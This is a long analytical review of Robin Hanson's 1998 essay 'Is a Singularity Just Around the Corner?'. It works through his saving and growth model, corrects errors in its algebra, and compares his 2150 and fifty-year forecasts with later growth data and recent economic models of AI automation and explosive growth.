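# Robin Hanson's 1998 essay "Is a Singularity Just Around the Corner?" and how it has held up

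## The essay's question and its model of saving and growth

"Is a Singularity Just Around the Corner?" is an essay on explosive economic growth that the economist Robin Hanson published in June 1998, in the second volume of the Journal of Transhumanism. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce had founded the journal early that year, according to the *Journal History* of the Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies, as it is now called. Transhumanists hope to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, and many of them had taken up an idea of the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, most likely between 2005 and 2030. Progress would then speed up greatly, because the new minds would drive it and would build still better minds in even less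 time. Vinge called this event the Singularity.

Hanson was then a health policy scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, and a member of the transhumanist Extropians email list. On 27 February 1998, in a message titled *Re: Singularity or Holocaust?*, he urged the list to start from standard models of economic growth "rather than just making up functional forms", and admitted that he still had to learn the field properly. The essay is dated one month later.

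In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) leaves superhuman minds aside and measures a singularity by economic growth. Consumption per person had doubled about every 35 years over the last few centuries, while computing power had doubled about every two years for half a century. Many enthusiasts expected economic growth to catch up with growth in computing power, and Hanson asks what a technology would have to do to make that happen. Statistics can check a claim about growth, but this measure shifts the subject a little. Vinge regarded superhuman intelligence as the essence of a singularity, so a world of ordinary human minds whose consumption doubled every two years would be in a singularity by Hanson's measure but not by Vinge's.

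The essay's slow and fast "growth modes" are the flat and steep parts of a single supply curve, though the term could be misread as meaning eras of history. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, did describe hunting and later eras as successive modes of growth, but that paper is separate and uses a different method. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, rightly discusses the two works under different headings.

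### Capital and the people who supply it

Consumption cannot keep growing for long unless capital grows too. Hanson uses "capital" for anything that helps make what people want, so a musician's skill counts as capital just as a factory does. People can use capital to make things to consume or to make more capital. The savings rate is the share that goes to making more capital. Saving in this sense includes schooling and research as well as building machines, so it is much broader than putting money in the bank.

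Every investment project has a rate of return, the yearly gain on the invested capital after inflation. The demand for capital consists of all the projects that current technology makes possible, ranked from best to worst. The more the world saves, the further down the ranking it invests, and the lower the return on the marginal project, the worst one that somebody still undertakes. The supply comes from savers, who want a higher return before they will set aside a larger share. New technology shifts the demand, but Hanson treats the supply as a matter of human nature and holds it fixed.

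Savers want a return for two reasons. The first is impatience, since people value later consumption less than present consumption. The discount rate is how much less they value it for each year of delay. At 3% a year, consumption 23 years away counts half as much as consumption today. The second reason is growth. Someone who expects to be richer next year will value an extra dollar less then than now. How much less depends on risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people consume more. (Formally, a = −c·u″/u′, where u is the utility of consuming at rate c.) Hanson sets it at 1, which makes utility the logarithm of consumption, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction.

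The last concept, internality, is the share of an investment's total return that the investor gets. An investor rarely collects the whole gain. For example, a firm may pay to develop a technique that its rivals then copy for free. Investment benefits other people on balance when internality is below 100%, but when it is above 100%, the investor gains partly at their expense.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for 1995 |
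|---|---|---|
| p | discount rate | 3% a year |
| a | risk aversion | 1 |
| n | growth of world population | 1.4% a year |
| g | growth of consumption per person | 2% a year |
| i | internality | 50% |
| r | market rate of return, which the investor receives | 5% a year |
| A | total return on the marginal project, to everyone | 10% a year |
| s | savings, the share of capital that makes more capital | 34% |

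The first five values are inputs, and the last three follow from them. Hanson's r is the return on capital in general, which is higher than the interest on a riskless bond. A and s are net of depreciation.

### Four equations and a curve

The model in the technical appendix consists of four equations:

- Supply: r = p + a·g
- Demand: A = A(s)
- Rental: r = i·A
- Accounting: g + n = s·A

In the supply equation, savers want compensation for waiting, and they want more of it the faster they expect to grow richer. The demand equation uses a placeholder, A(s), for the return technology offers on the marginal project when the world saves a share s. Hanson gives no formula for it. The rental equation relates the total return to the part that reaches the investor. In the accounting equation, the total economy, measured as population times consumption per person, grows at the rate at which saved capital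 produces new capital.

With the 1995 figures, the supply equation gives r = 3% + 1 × 2% = 5%. The rental equation converts this to a total return of 5% / 0.5 = 10%, and the accounting equation then gives savings of 3.4% / 10% = 34%. Hanson also divides savings by internality to get a "savings fraction" s/i of 68%, which matters more than s itself.

To obtain the supply curve, set the two expressions for r equal, so that i·A = p + a·g. Accounting gives g = s·A − n. Substituting this for g and collecting the terms in A leaves

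A = (p − a·n) / (i − a·s).

The 1995 numbers fit, because 1.6% divided by 0.16 is 10%. As s rises towards i/a, the denominator approaches zero and the return that savers require goes to infinity.

The printed algebra contains two errors. Hanson gives the growth rate as g = s·(p − n) / (i − a·s), which for 1995 comes to 3.4%. That is g + n, the growth of the whole economy, because the formula omits a final subtraction of population growth. The correct version is g = (s·p − i·n) / (i − a·s), which gives the 2% used as an input. This error doesn't affect the argument, since both expressions go to infinity at the same point. The second error is a reversed inequality. Hanson states that the curve has its shape "for p < a n", but the required return would then be negative. The condition must be p > a·n, which held comfortably in 1995, when p was 3% and a·n was 1.4%. The main text states the condition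 correctly when it warns that population growth must stay below about twice its current rate.

When a = 1, multiplying the formula for A by i gives investors' own return, r = (p − n) / (1 − s/i). Internality now affects this return only through the savings fraction. A few values show the shape of the curve when population grows at 1.4%.

| Savings fraction s/i | Market return r | Growth per person g |
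|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| 68% (1995) | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| 90% | 16% | 13% |
| 99% | 160% | 157% |

The curve bends because of a feedback between returns and growth. If the market return rises by one point, growth rises by s/i points, by the rental and accounting equations. Savers who expect to grow richer faster then want a return that is higher by the same s/i points, which raises growth again, and the cycle repeats. At a savings fraction of 68%, each round is about two thirds of the one before, and the initial one-point rise in the return grows to roughly three points. At 99%, each round is nearly as large as the one before, and the total rise is a hundred points.

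The model therefore has two modes. On the flat part of the curve, better technology mostly increases saving and barely changes the return. On the steep part, the savings fraction is almost at its maximum, so further improvements in technology can only raise returns and growth.

### What explosive growth would need

Hanson defines an economic singularity as growth in consumption per person far above the discount rate (g much greater than p). In his model, this requires that i be below a, that s be close to i/a, and that the return on the marginal project be very large.

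Hanson considers the last condition the hardest to meet. The economy grows at s·A, and s cannot exceed 1, so total growth can never exceed the return on the marginal project, which is the worst project that anyone in the world still finds worth doing. If consumption per person grew by 40% a year, it would double about every two years, matching the pace of computing, and savers would want a 43% return. At an internality of 50%, the marginal project would then have to yield 86% a year in total, compared with 10% in 1995. A few inventions with spectacular returns would not raise the return on the marginal project, and most of Hanson's doubts about single technologies are based on this.

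The requirement that i be below a comes from the ceiling on saving. Since s has to approach i/a and cannot exceed 1, i/a must be less than 1. With a at 1, this means that investment must benefit outsiders on balance. If internality were instead 120%, because investors profited partly by damaging others, the formula would give a total return of only 8% even at s = 1, and consumption per person could grow by no more than 6.6% a year. Investors' gains would exceed the growth their projects produced by too much, because the supply equation allows a gap of only three points between return and growth.

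The remaining condition, on savings, follows from the other two. If the marginal project would still earn a very high return when savings stood at i/a, the demand curve can only cross the supply curve high on its steep part, where s is automatically close to i/a. In the 40% example, s comes out at 48%, close to the internality of 50%, without any deliberate adjustment. Hanson describes this condition as a matter of careful balance, and Sandberg reads it as a need for "fine-tuning", which is stronger than the equations support. The condition would be a separate concern only if internality changed as savings rose, a dependence that Hanson considers probably weak and leaves out.

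### How far the assumptions hold

Hanson's argument depends on the supply curve staying fixed while technology changes. He defends this assumption partly with observations of how people save and partly with an evolutionary argument. A parent who gives up something now for a child one generation later helps someone who shares only half the parent's genes. Natural selection should therefore produce people who discount by a factor of two per generation, or about 3% a year. Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, had reached a similar result, a long-term real interest rate of about 2%.

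The evolutionary argument has not held up well. Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment also titled *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, endorse the biological approach but show that Rogers's interest rate does not follow from it. One of their objections is that a mother of 20 can save for the day when her newborn daughter is 20, and a mother of 30 for the day when hers is 30. Discounting by half over 20 years implies a rate of about 3.5% a year, and over 30 years about 2.3%. A single market rate cannot match both, so relatedness alone does not fix the rate. Hanson's 3% may still describe how people behave, but the evolutionary argument no longer supports treating it as a constant of human nature.

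Historical interest rates also fit Hanson's supply equation poorly if preferences are fixed. Stefanski and Trew (2020), in *Selection, Patience, and the Interest Rate*, start from essentially the same equation, with a equal to 1. They report that the global real interest rate fell from around 12% in the fourteenth century to just over 1% today, and that the return on English land fell from around 10% to between 1% and 2%. Yet growth per person was near zero until about 1800 and rose afterwards, so with fixed preferences returns should have risen. Hanson's own table shows returns rising from 3% in 1750 to 5% in 1995, but those values are implied by his model, and he claims only that they are "roughly within reason". Stefanski and Trew conclude that people have become more patient, because patient parents have more children and pass their patience on.

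Interest rates and land rents are not the same as Hanson's r, which includes the reward for risk, but Stefanski and Trew found that changes in risk could not account for the decline. The better defence of a fixed discount rate is that selection works slowly. In their model, the fall in rates levels off so much that it is hard to see even in data since 1870, so a fixed rate may be tolerable for a forecast of a century or two. I would not rely on it for longer forecasts, and Hanson no longer seems to either. The post *Long Views Are Coming*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, names "the day when the dominant actors take a long view" as a key future date.

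The model also has only one kind of capital, which Hanson calls its main simplification. It combines workers' skills and machines into a single stock that grows through saving. But a factory can double its machines in a year, while raising and training a new engineer takes more than twenty. The simplification matters because a wide range of standard growth models turn explosive once capital can substitute very effectively for labour, as Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* shows. In Hanson's equations, a shortage of workers could appear only as a poor return on the marginal project inside A(s), the function for which he gives no formula. The model can therefore be used to work out which returns and savings go with explosive growth, but not whether any given technology would supply them. Within months, Hanson addressed part of this gap in *Economic Growth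 Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998), which explicitly lets machines replace human labour.

Hanson admits to choosing the internality of 50% "somewhat arbitrarily". In the 1995 row, an internality of 25% would give a total return of 20% and savings of 17%, while 80% would give a return of about 6% and savings of 54%. Hanson's one rough check is to add back depreciation of 5% a year, which raises savings from 34% to 56%, broadly in line with standard figures for investment. The same adjustment would give about 34% for an internality of 25% and 75% for one of 80%, so the check only weakly supports the choice of 50%.

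The savings fraction, s/i, doesn't have this problem because i cancels out, leaving total growth divided by the market return, or 3.4% over 5%. But the market return is the assumed discount rate plus growth, so the 68% doesn't depend on any measurement of actual saving. The fraction would be 57% with a discount rate of 4%, and 85% with a rate of 2%. With a rate of 1% it would be 113%, which is above the ceiling, because the discount rate would be lower than population growth and the curve would lose its shape. Hanson gets his date for fast growth, around 2150, by extending this fraction to 100%.

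## When fast growth would come: two forecasts from 1998 and the record since

Hanson made two forecasts of explosive growth in 1998 that differ by about a century. The essay, dated 30 March, points to about 2150. In a short message posted on 5 June, Hanson expected a jump to much faster growth within about fifty years. The essay extends a trend in saving that began in 1750, while the message relies on how growth has sped up throughout human history.

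### A straight line to 2150

The essay's savings fraction is total growth divided by the market return:

s/i = (g + n) / (p + a·g).

With the discount rate at 3% and risk aversion at 1, Hanson works out the fraction for four years.

| Year | Countries in the data | Growth per person g | Population growth n | Savings fraction s/i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 2 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 13% |
| 1825 | 7 | 0.8% | 0.5% | 34% |
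| 1905 | 29 | 1.3% | 0.9% | 50% |
| 1995 | over 100 | 2.0% | 1.4% | 68% |

Since 1825 the fraction has risen by about 0.2 percentage points a year. At that pace the remaining 32 points would take 160 years, until about 2150. Hanson calls it "possible, though not obvious" that the historical trends will end in a singularity around then.

A fraction of 100% means infinite growth, since the supply curve has no upper limit there. With a at 1, growth per person at any lower fraction is

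g = (p − n) / (1 − s/i) − p.

A steady rise in the fraction therefore raises growth slowly at first and sharply in the last few decades. If population keeps growing at 1.4%, the trend implies growth per person of 3.2% in 2025, 4.6% in 2050, 11.5% in 2100 and 50% in 2140.

The date also depends heavily on the discount rate. With the same growth figures and method, a rate of 2% instead of 3% gives a date of about 2060, and a rate of 4% gives about 2245. Since the case for exactly 3% is weak, the forecast could be off by ninety years in either direction even if the trend continued.

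### The trend since 1995

The trend, which would put the savings fraction at 74% in 2025, has not continued. According to the World Bank's *Constant GDP per capita for the World* (2025), output per person grew by 2.0% in 2023 and 1.9% in 2024. The United Nations figures in Statistics Times' *World population* (2025) put population growth at 0.84% in 2025. Adding the last two rates gives total growth of 2.74% and a savings fraction of 2.74 / 4.9, or 56%, well below the 1995 value.

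The result changes little under the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) more generous measure, which gives more weight to poorer, faster-growing countries than the World Bank's dollar series does. The IMF expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). That implies growth per person of about 2.3% and a fraction of 59%. Even total growth of 3.5% would raise the fraction only to 62%.

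Slower population growth explains between half and three fifths of the 18-point gap between 74% and 56%, depending on which change is calculated first. If growth per person stays at 2%, the fall in population growth from 1.4% to 0.84% lowers the fraction by 11 points. If growth per person had first risen to 3.2%, as the trend requires, the same fall would have lowered it by 9 points. The rest of the gap comes from growth per person not speeding up. At the current rate of population growth, a fraction of 74% would require growth per person of about 5.3% a year.

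If population growth had stayed at its 1750 rate of 0.4%, the fraction for 1995 would have been 48%, so faster population growth accounts for 20 of the 55 points gained since 1750. Population growth was already slowing when Hanson wrote, having peaked at 2.28% in 1963, according to Statistics Times. At that rate, the formula gives 76% even with no growth in consumption per person, and more with any growth. Hanson's table has no row between 1905 and 1995, but one for 1963 would have shown the fraction falling over the next three decades.

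In the same projections, population growth falls to 0.5% by 2046 and the population is shrinking by 2084. If growth per person stayed at 2%, the savings fraction would return to its 1905 level of 50% by 2046. Slower population growth lowers the fraction without lowering growth per person, which is what matters for a singularity in Hanson's sense. The fraction is therefore a poor gauge of progress towards one.

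Growth per person is the better measure, and it is no higher now than in 1995. Its earlier rise in Hanson's table, from 1.3% in 1905 to 2.0% in 1995, may not show much acceleration either. Coefficient Giving points out that growth per person in the most advanced economies has been about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. Some of the rise in the table probably came from poorer countries catching up, and some from the data expanding from 29 countries to over 100.

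Hanson's figures and today's are not strictly comparable. His are growth rates of consumption per person for a changing set of countries, and he warns that the one for 1750 is "very crude". The recent figures measure world output in single years. These differences might change the fraction by a few points, but they are unlikely to hide more than a doubling of growth per person.

### A faster era within fifty years

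The June message describes economic history as a series of growth eras, each with a roughly constant doubling time. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998) estimates that output doubles every 15 years in the present era. "If history is a guide", a new era may begin within the next 50 years or so, and its doubling time would be between one month and four years.

The reasoning is in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which Hanson first wrote in September 1998 and revised until late 2000. He announced one revision in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (Hanson 2000), saying that in it he "basically" predicted a singularity in the next century.

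In the May 2000 version, Hanson uses 54 estimates of world output, reaching back two million years. Most come from the economic historian Brad De Long, who had to infer early income per person from how fast the population grew. Hanson then looks for a few exponential curves that add up to this history. Each curve represents a way of life that grows at its own constant rate. A fast-growing one can exist for a long time with little effect on total growth, until it overtakes the slower ones and determines how fast the whole economy grows.

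A sum of four such curves fits the data with an average error of 1.8%. The best single hyperbola, a curve that goes to infinity at a fixed date (in this case 2004), has an error of 10%. Hanson also tries a more flexible combination in which two curves x and y join as

(x^q + y^q)^(1/q).

When q is 1, this is an ordinary sum. A higher q makes the switch from one era to the next more abrupt, and a q near zero makes it very slow. The estimates of q are 2.4 for the move from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the move from farming to industry. Hanson's explanation is that farming competed with hunting for land and labour and so replaced it, while farming and industry helped each other grow.

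| Era | Doubling time, sum of four | Dominant from | Doubling time, combination of three | Dominant from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| (no clear era) | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson prefers the combination because it fits slightly better with the same number of parameters and doesn't need the 58-year curve, which corresponds to no obvious way of life. It implies that in 2020 the farming and industry curves would have equal weight and world output would be growing at about 5.5% a year, rising toward 11%. Actual growth in the mid-2020s is around 3%. De Long's series includes an extra fourfold rise in output since 1800, or about 0.7 points a year, to allow for new kinds of goods that ordinary statistics miss. Adding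 this still leaves growth below 4%.

### Dating the next era

To make a forecast from these curves, Hanson assumes that the next transition will resemble earlier ones in how many times output doubles before an era ends and how much faster it grows in the new era. Each past era supplies a sample value. Because there are so few samples, he adds the evolution of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about 16 times in 550 million years.

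With the sum of four curves, the sample dates for the next era are 1963, 2032, 2066 and, from brain growth, 2162, and the doubling times range from under three weeks to four years. With the preferred combination, the doubling times are all between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. The dates are 1976, 1996 and 2072, the first two of which had already passed when Hanson wrote. Counting only the growth of the leading curve while it leads gives 2067, 2075 and 2120 instead. Hanson calls the agreement among the doubling times "remarkably precise", but there are only three of them, and one is based on brain growth. The 54 data points help determine the shape of the curves, but they do not add to the two transitions in human history.

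Hanson tests the method by fitting it only to data up to 1900. The sum of four curves then predicts a 35-fold rise in output over the twentieth century, close to the 37-fold rise in De Long's series. The combination predicts only a 22-fold rise, mainly because it puts the midpoint of the move to industry in 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time hardly changes. Hanson concludes that the method is better at predicting how fast the economy will grow in an era than when the era will come. He is also more cautious in the finished paper's abstract than in the drafts, writing that the record "weakly suggests" a new era within a century, with a doubling time of days.

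The early data are less reliable than the close fit suggests. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, traces one of Hanson's two replacement figures for the hunting era to a paper with an apparent arithmetic error. The paper's own assumptions give nearly ten million people, but it reports half a million. The other figure comes from genetic evidence, which indicates the size of the breeding population that left descendants, not the total number of people alive. Growth in the hunting era still looks slow, since the older figures that Hanson discarded also imply a doubling about every 200,000 years. But the number of doublings, which the forecast dates depend on, is much less certain.

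In 2008 Hanson presented the forecast to a wider audience in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. Farming had grown about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 60 times as fast as farming. A similar jump would multiply the growth rate by 60 to 250, and the economy would double in "a week to a month". That range follows from the 6.3-year doubling time in Hanson's preferred fit. The article itself gives a doubling time of 15 years for today's economy, which would produce a range of three weeks to three months.

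The article counts nine doublings of output under hunting, seven under farming and ten so far under industry, which makes the next era look "already overdue". A comparison with brain growth instead puts the next era around 2075. But two of the ten industrial doublings come from De Long's fourfold adjustment for better and more varied goods. Roodman objects that goods also improved and multiplied before 1800, for which De Long makes no allowance. Without the adjustment, output had doubled eight times under industry by 2008, between farming's seven and hunting's nine, so the next era would not be overdue.

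### The same history without eras

In Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory*, Roodman credits Hanson with being the first to study output, not just population, over so long a span. In Roodman's own model, which has no separate eras, the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, and random shocks push it up or down. In the version he prefers, fitted to output since 10,000 BC, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half. Farming and industry then need no special explanation, because they are periods when a process that was always accelerating ran ahead of its average.

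When the model is projected forward, output reaches infinity at a median date of 2047. Roodman does not take the infinity literally, because the model leaves out natural resources and people's responses to rapid change. He reads it as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. The date has moved later as data came in, which weakens the result's apparent support for Hanson's June forecast. With output only up to 2000, the median was 2031, and with De Long's series it was 2022. Adding nineteen more years of data moved the median from 2031 to 2047. Growth since 1960 has fallen increasingly short of the model's projections, and the same slowdown in acceleration weakens the case for the essay's trend.

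A newer statistical study goes in the opposite direction. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) argues that total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain, grows by a fixed amount each year rather than by a percentage, as economists usually assume. In the United States, productivity has risen each year since 1947 by about 2.5% of its 1947 level, so its growth rate has fallen from 2.5% to about 1%. A straight line fitted to the years before 1984 predicts the following decades well, whereas an exponential curve overshoots. In most of the 23 countries studied, the exponential model's ten-year forecast errors are 30% to 60% larger.

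If productivity keeps growing this way, its percentage growth will continue to fall, and the essay's trend is unlikely to resume. The finding is less of a problem for the idea of growth eras, because Jones and colleagues also find that the amount productivity gains each year jumped in the 1930s, and they associate such jumps with industrial revolutions. Their American data start in 1890, so they can show how productivity behaves within the industrial era but not how likely that era is to end.

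### Why the dates differ, and what can be judged

The two forecasts differ partly because they date different events. The essay's 2150 is when growth would become infinite, while the June message dates the start of a faster era. On the essay's trend, output would be doubling every four years by about 2115, which is the slowest rate in the message's range. Even by that measure, the forecasts are more than sixty years apart.

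The remaining difference comes from what each method treats as normal. All four of the essay's data points come from the last 250 years, and the essay assumes that the effects of many technologies will gradually add up. Its model allows a sudden switch, but Hanson asks for a reason to think that some technology could cause one. The later paper doesn't require such a reason, because it treats sudden switches as something that has happened at certain intervals, whatever the cause, and so may happen again.

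Thirty years on, the fraction saved has fallen, not risen as forecast, and growth per person has not accelerated. Fast growth could still arrive by 2150, but the savings trend is no longer a reason to expect it.

The growth-era forecast is harder to test. Its preferred version has overestimated growth since 2020, which counts against the fitted curves, but the prediction of a new era doesn't depend on them alone. A new era would also come with little warning. In one of Hanson's examples, it raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% of its previous value in one year and by 6% in the next. In an economy growing at 3.1%, the 6% rise would bring growth to 3.3%, which nobody could tell from an ordinary good year. Within six years of that rise, the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

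The one possible early sign is a small part of the economy that already grows at the new era's speed. Hanson notes that the number of scientific journals doubled about every 15 years from 1750, when world output took about a century to double. In 2000, his candidate for the next era was computer hardware, with a doubling time of one to two years. That would fit the June message but is far slower than the doubling times of weeks or days in the later versions. Ordinary growth in the world economy today is weak evidence against any of these versions, and will remain so until the forecast periods end, around 2048 for the June message's fifty years and around 2100 for the finished paper's century.

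## Why Hanson doubted that one technology could do it, and how AI compares

The date of 2150 assumes that many technologies slowly add up. Enthusiasts in 1998 often expected a single technology to bring explosive growth much sooner, and much of Hanson's essay explains why that is unlikely. He thinks a technology that improved the world's best projects usually could not speed up growth by itself, even though those projects may already pay far more than the market return.

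### Investment races

Hanson's reason is that competition among investors drives the high returns down. Hardly anyone holds a long-term right to carry out a future project. Microsoft's control of PC operating systems let it make many lucrative investments, but it had won that control in open competition, and its rivals had competed harder because they could foresee the reward.

Suppose a project would return 2% a year if started now, and one percentage point more for each year of delay. If the market return is 5%, the project becomes worth starting in year 3. It would return 12% if started in year 10, but an investor who waited that long would lose it to a rival. Somebody therefore starts it in year 3, and nobody earns the extra seven points. If a new technology adds two points to the project's return, somebody starts it in year 1 instead and still earns 5%.

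A technology that greatly improves a moderate number of projects may therefore not change growth or returns. Hanson's argument assumes that investors anticipate the technology. If it surprised them, many projects would simultaneously pay more than the market return, and whoever moved first would keep the difference until rivals caught up. So the argument is weaker for a sudden breakthrough than for a long-expected one.

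In the slow mode, growth depends on how many projects are worth doing. A technology that opens up many new projects leads people to save more, which raises growth somewhat. To raise growth enormously, a technology must raise the return on the marginal project, which it can do only by improving almost every kind of investment.

### Bottlenecks

Very broad use is hard to achieve because production needs many different inputs. Hanson lists land, raw materials, energy, specialised workers and machines, distribution, legal judgments and regulatory approval, among others. Even if an input making up 10% of costs became free, the same money would buy only 1/0.9 times as much output, a gain of about 11%, if that input could not replace any of the others.

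In one of Hanson's examples, consumers would still pay most of their electricity bills even if generation cost almost nothing, because most of the price covers transport. Computer hardware was getting cheaper very fast, but nobody could train people as fast to understand both computers and a particular line of business. Faster computers also do little for physical processes that take a fixed time.

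Hanson concludes that the world economy needs a long time to absorb even a technology as broad as the computer. He does not rule out an exception, but he asks anyone who expects one to explain, "in standard economic terminology", why the technology would meet the conditions.

### Machines that replace workers

The main objection is that AI might be such an exception. Labour receives around two thirds of American GDP, according to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), so it is a far larger input than the 10% in the example. AI that could do most human work would make most of production cheaper at once. It would also do the work of the trained professionals whom Hanson named as a bottleneck.

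The essay does not discuss this case, but Hanson soon did. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts from a standard production function:

Y = T · L^0.25 · K^0.5 · M^0.02

Output Y depends on general technology T, labour L, ordinary computers M, and all other capital K, including education. Technology improves by 1% a year, the population grows by 1.5%, and computer prices halve every two years. That is a fall of about 29% from one year to the next, or 35% a year as a continuously compounded rate, which is the kind of rate the formula needs. While humans do all the labour, steady growth is

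(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 35%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3%.

Once machines can replace workers, investors can add labour as fast as they can pay for it, and its price falls with the price of computing. The exponent for labour then joins the one for computers:

(1% + 0.27 × 35%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45%.

In this scenario, the economy doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. If customers still want human service in some jobs, and those jobs keep an exponent of 0.05, the economy grows about 31% a year and doubles every 27 months. Human wages eventually fall as fast as computer prices, although people who own capital can still grow richer.

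The essay's supply equation implies that growth of this kind needs a marginal project that returns more than 40% a year. Hanson's second model allows such returns because extra machines no longer run short of workers to operate them. But it leaves out most of the slow inputs that the essay stresses. It assumes that new capital is ready for use at once and that computer prices keep falling at the same pace whatever else happens. Small changes in the model's parameters can also change its results greatly. In a variant where technology improves with experience, lowering labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 there is no steady growth rate. The model shows that AI could meet the essay's conditions, but its exact growth rates deserve little trust.

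### How many bottlenecks would remain

Economists have since argued mainly about how much work AI would leave for humans, and for how long. In 2021 Tom Davidson, writing for Coefficient Giving, judged it plausible but far from certain that growth would exceed 30% a year by 2100. Until about 1880, higher output had supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Then richer families began to have fewer children, so higher output no longer led to more people. AI systems could restore the feedback by taking the place of the missing people. The experts in a survey Davidson cites thought it 90% likely that growth per person would average less than 5% until 2100, but nobody had asked them to consider advanced AI.

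Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, give about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They consider whether a new bottleneck could prevent it. Growth has sped up roughly thirtyfold since the farming era, and one new bottleneck, slow population growth, appeared along the way. From this record alone, they derive a 40% chance that another will appear before growth speeds up tenfold. They then lower that estimate because the world could use about a thousand times more energy and build on nearly a hundred times more land.

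Those numbers are about how much of a resource exists, but Hanson worried mostly about how fast people can put resources to use. For evidence on speed, Erdil and Besiroglu rely mainly on China, where growth reached about 15% in the best years, half the rate they count as explosive.

Jones and Tonetti give the most detailed case for the power of bottlenecks, which they call weak links. In their model every task is essential. If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of costs, output rises by a factor of

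(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

The elasticity σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3 in their simulations. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so at that value unlimited free software would raise GDP by less than 1%, or by 2% if σ were 0.5. With σ at 0.3, infinite productivity in cognitive work worth a third of GDP would raise GDP by less than a fifth.

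This calculation assumes that the workers and machines AI displaces stay idle. Erdil and Besiroglu use a similar formula but assume they move to the remaining tasks, which multiplies the result by another factor of 1 / (1 − s). Automating the same third of GDP then yields a gain of nearly 80%. Spread over ten years, that would add about six points a year to growth but still not bring it near 30%.

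The results change if automation keeps spreading. Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which new ideas speed up automation and automation speeds up new ideas. If machines keep improving relative to people at the pace seen in American private business, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If they improve everywhere as fast as in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti estimated past automation partly by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines took over in which year, a method they call "heroic".

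Their simulation bears on an earlier debate, *The Great Inflection?* (2023), in which Clancy and Besiroglu discussed what would follow if AI could do most or all human tasks. Clancy put the chance of a decade of growth at ten or more times the usual rate at 10% to 20%, because a century of automating dock work, assembly lines and calculation had left American growth at about 2% a year. Besiroglu put it at 65%, because one AI system could take over many tasks at once and companies can buy more computing power much faster than they can train engineers.

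Clancy is right that past growth shows no sign of acceleration. But in Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, for 75 years an economy that will eventually automate everything grows almost identically to one that never will. We therefore cannot tell from a century of steady growth which kind of economy we have.

Other recent models produce explosive growth much sooner. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors, and reaches a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent a singularity if machines take over further tasks quickly enough. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), growth becomes explosive when firms accumulate both data and capital, though neither is enough alone.

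Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, agrees that growth can accelerate, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. These economists disagree more about how quickly machines will take over the last tasks than about whether explosive growth is possible.

The last tasks that need people matter so much because they make the return on the marginal project fall as the world saves more. Each additional machine has fewer workers to complement it. When machines can do everything, output is proportional to capital and extra saving no longer lowers the return, so Hanson's demand curve, which normally slopes down, becomes flat. If machines are then productive enough, the economy meets the essay's hardest condition.

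### Interest rates as a test

The supply equation can also help show what investors expect. If they expected consumption per person to grow by 30% a year, they would want an annual return of 3% + 30% = 33%. Even if they were sure that such growth wouldn't start for twenty years, they would require an average annual return of about 14% over the next thirty years.

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) applies this reasoning to long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. Fear of extinction would also raise these rates, because people who may not be alive later have less reason to save. In Hanson's equation, a yearly risk of extinction adds to the discount rate. In an earlier essay, Chow and colleagues observed that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low, and inferred that either investors did not expect such powerful AI for decades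 or markets were badly wrong.

Rates have risen since then. In August 2026 the US Treasury sold 30-year inflation-protected bonds at a real yield of 2.97%, the highest in nearly 25 years, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). AI does not appear to be the cause. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) find that the natural rate, the short-term real rate that investors expect once temporary disturbances have passed, has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. But in the three-day periods around major AI releases, each of their four measures of it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points.

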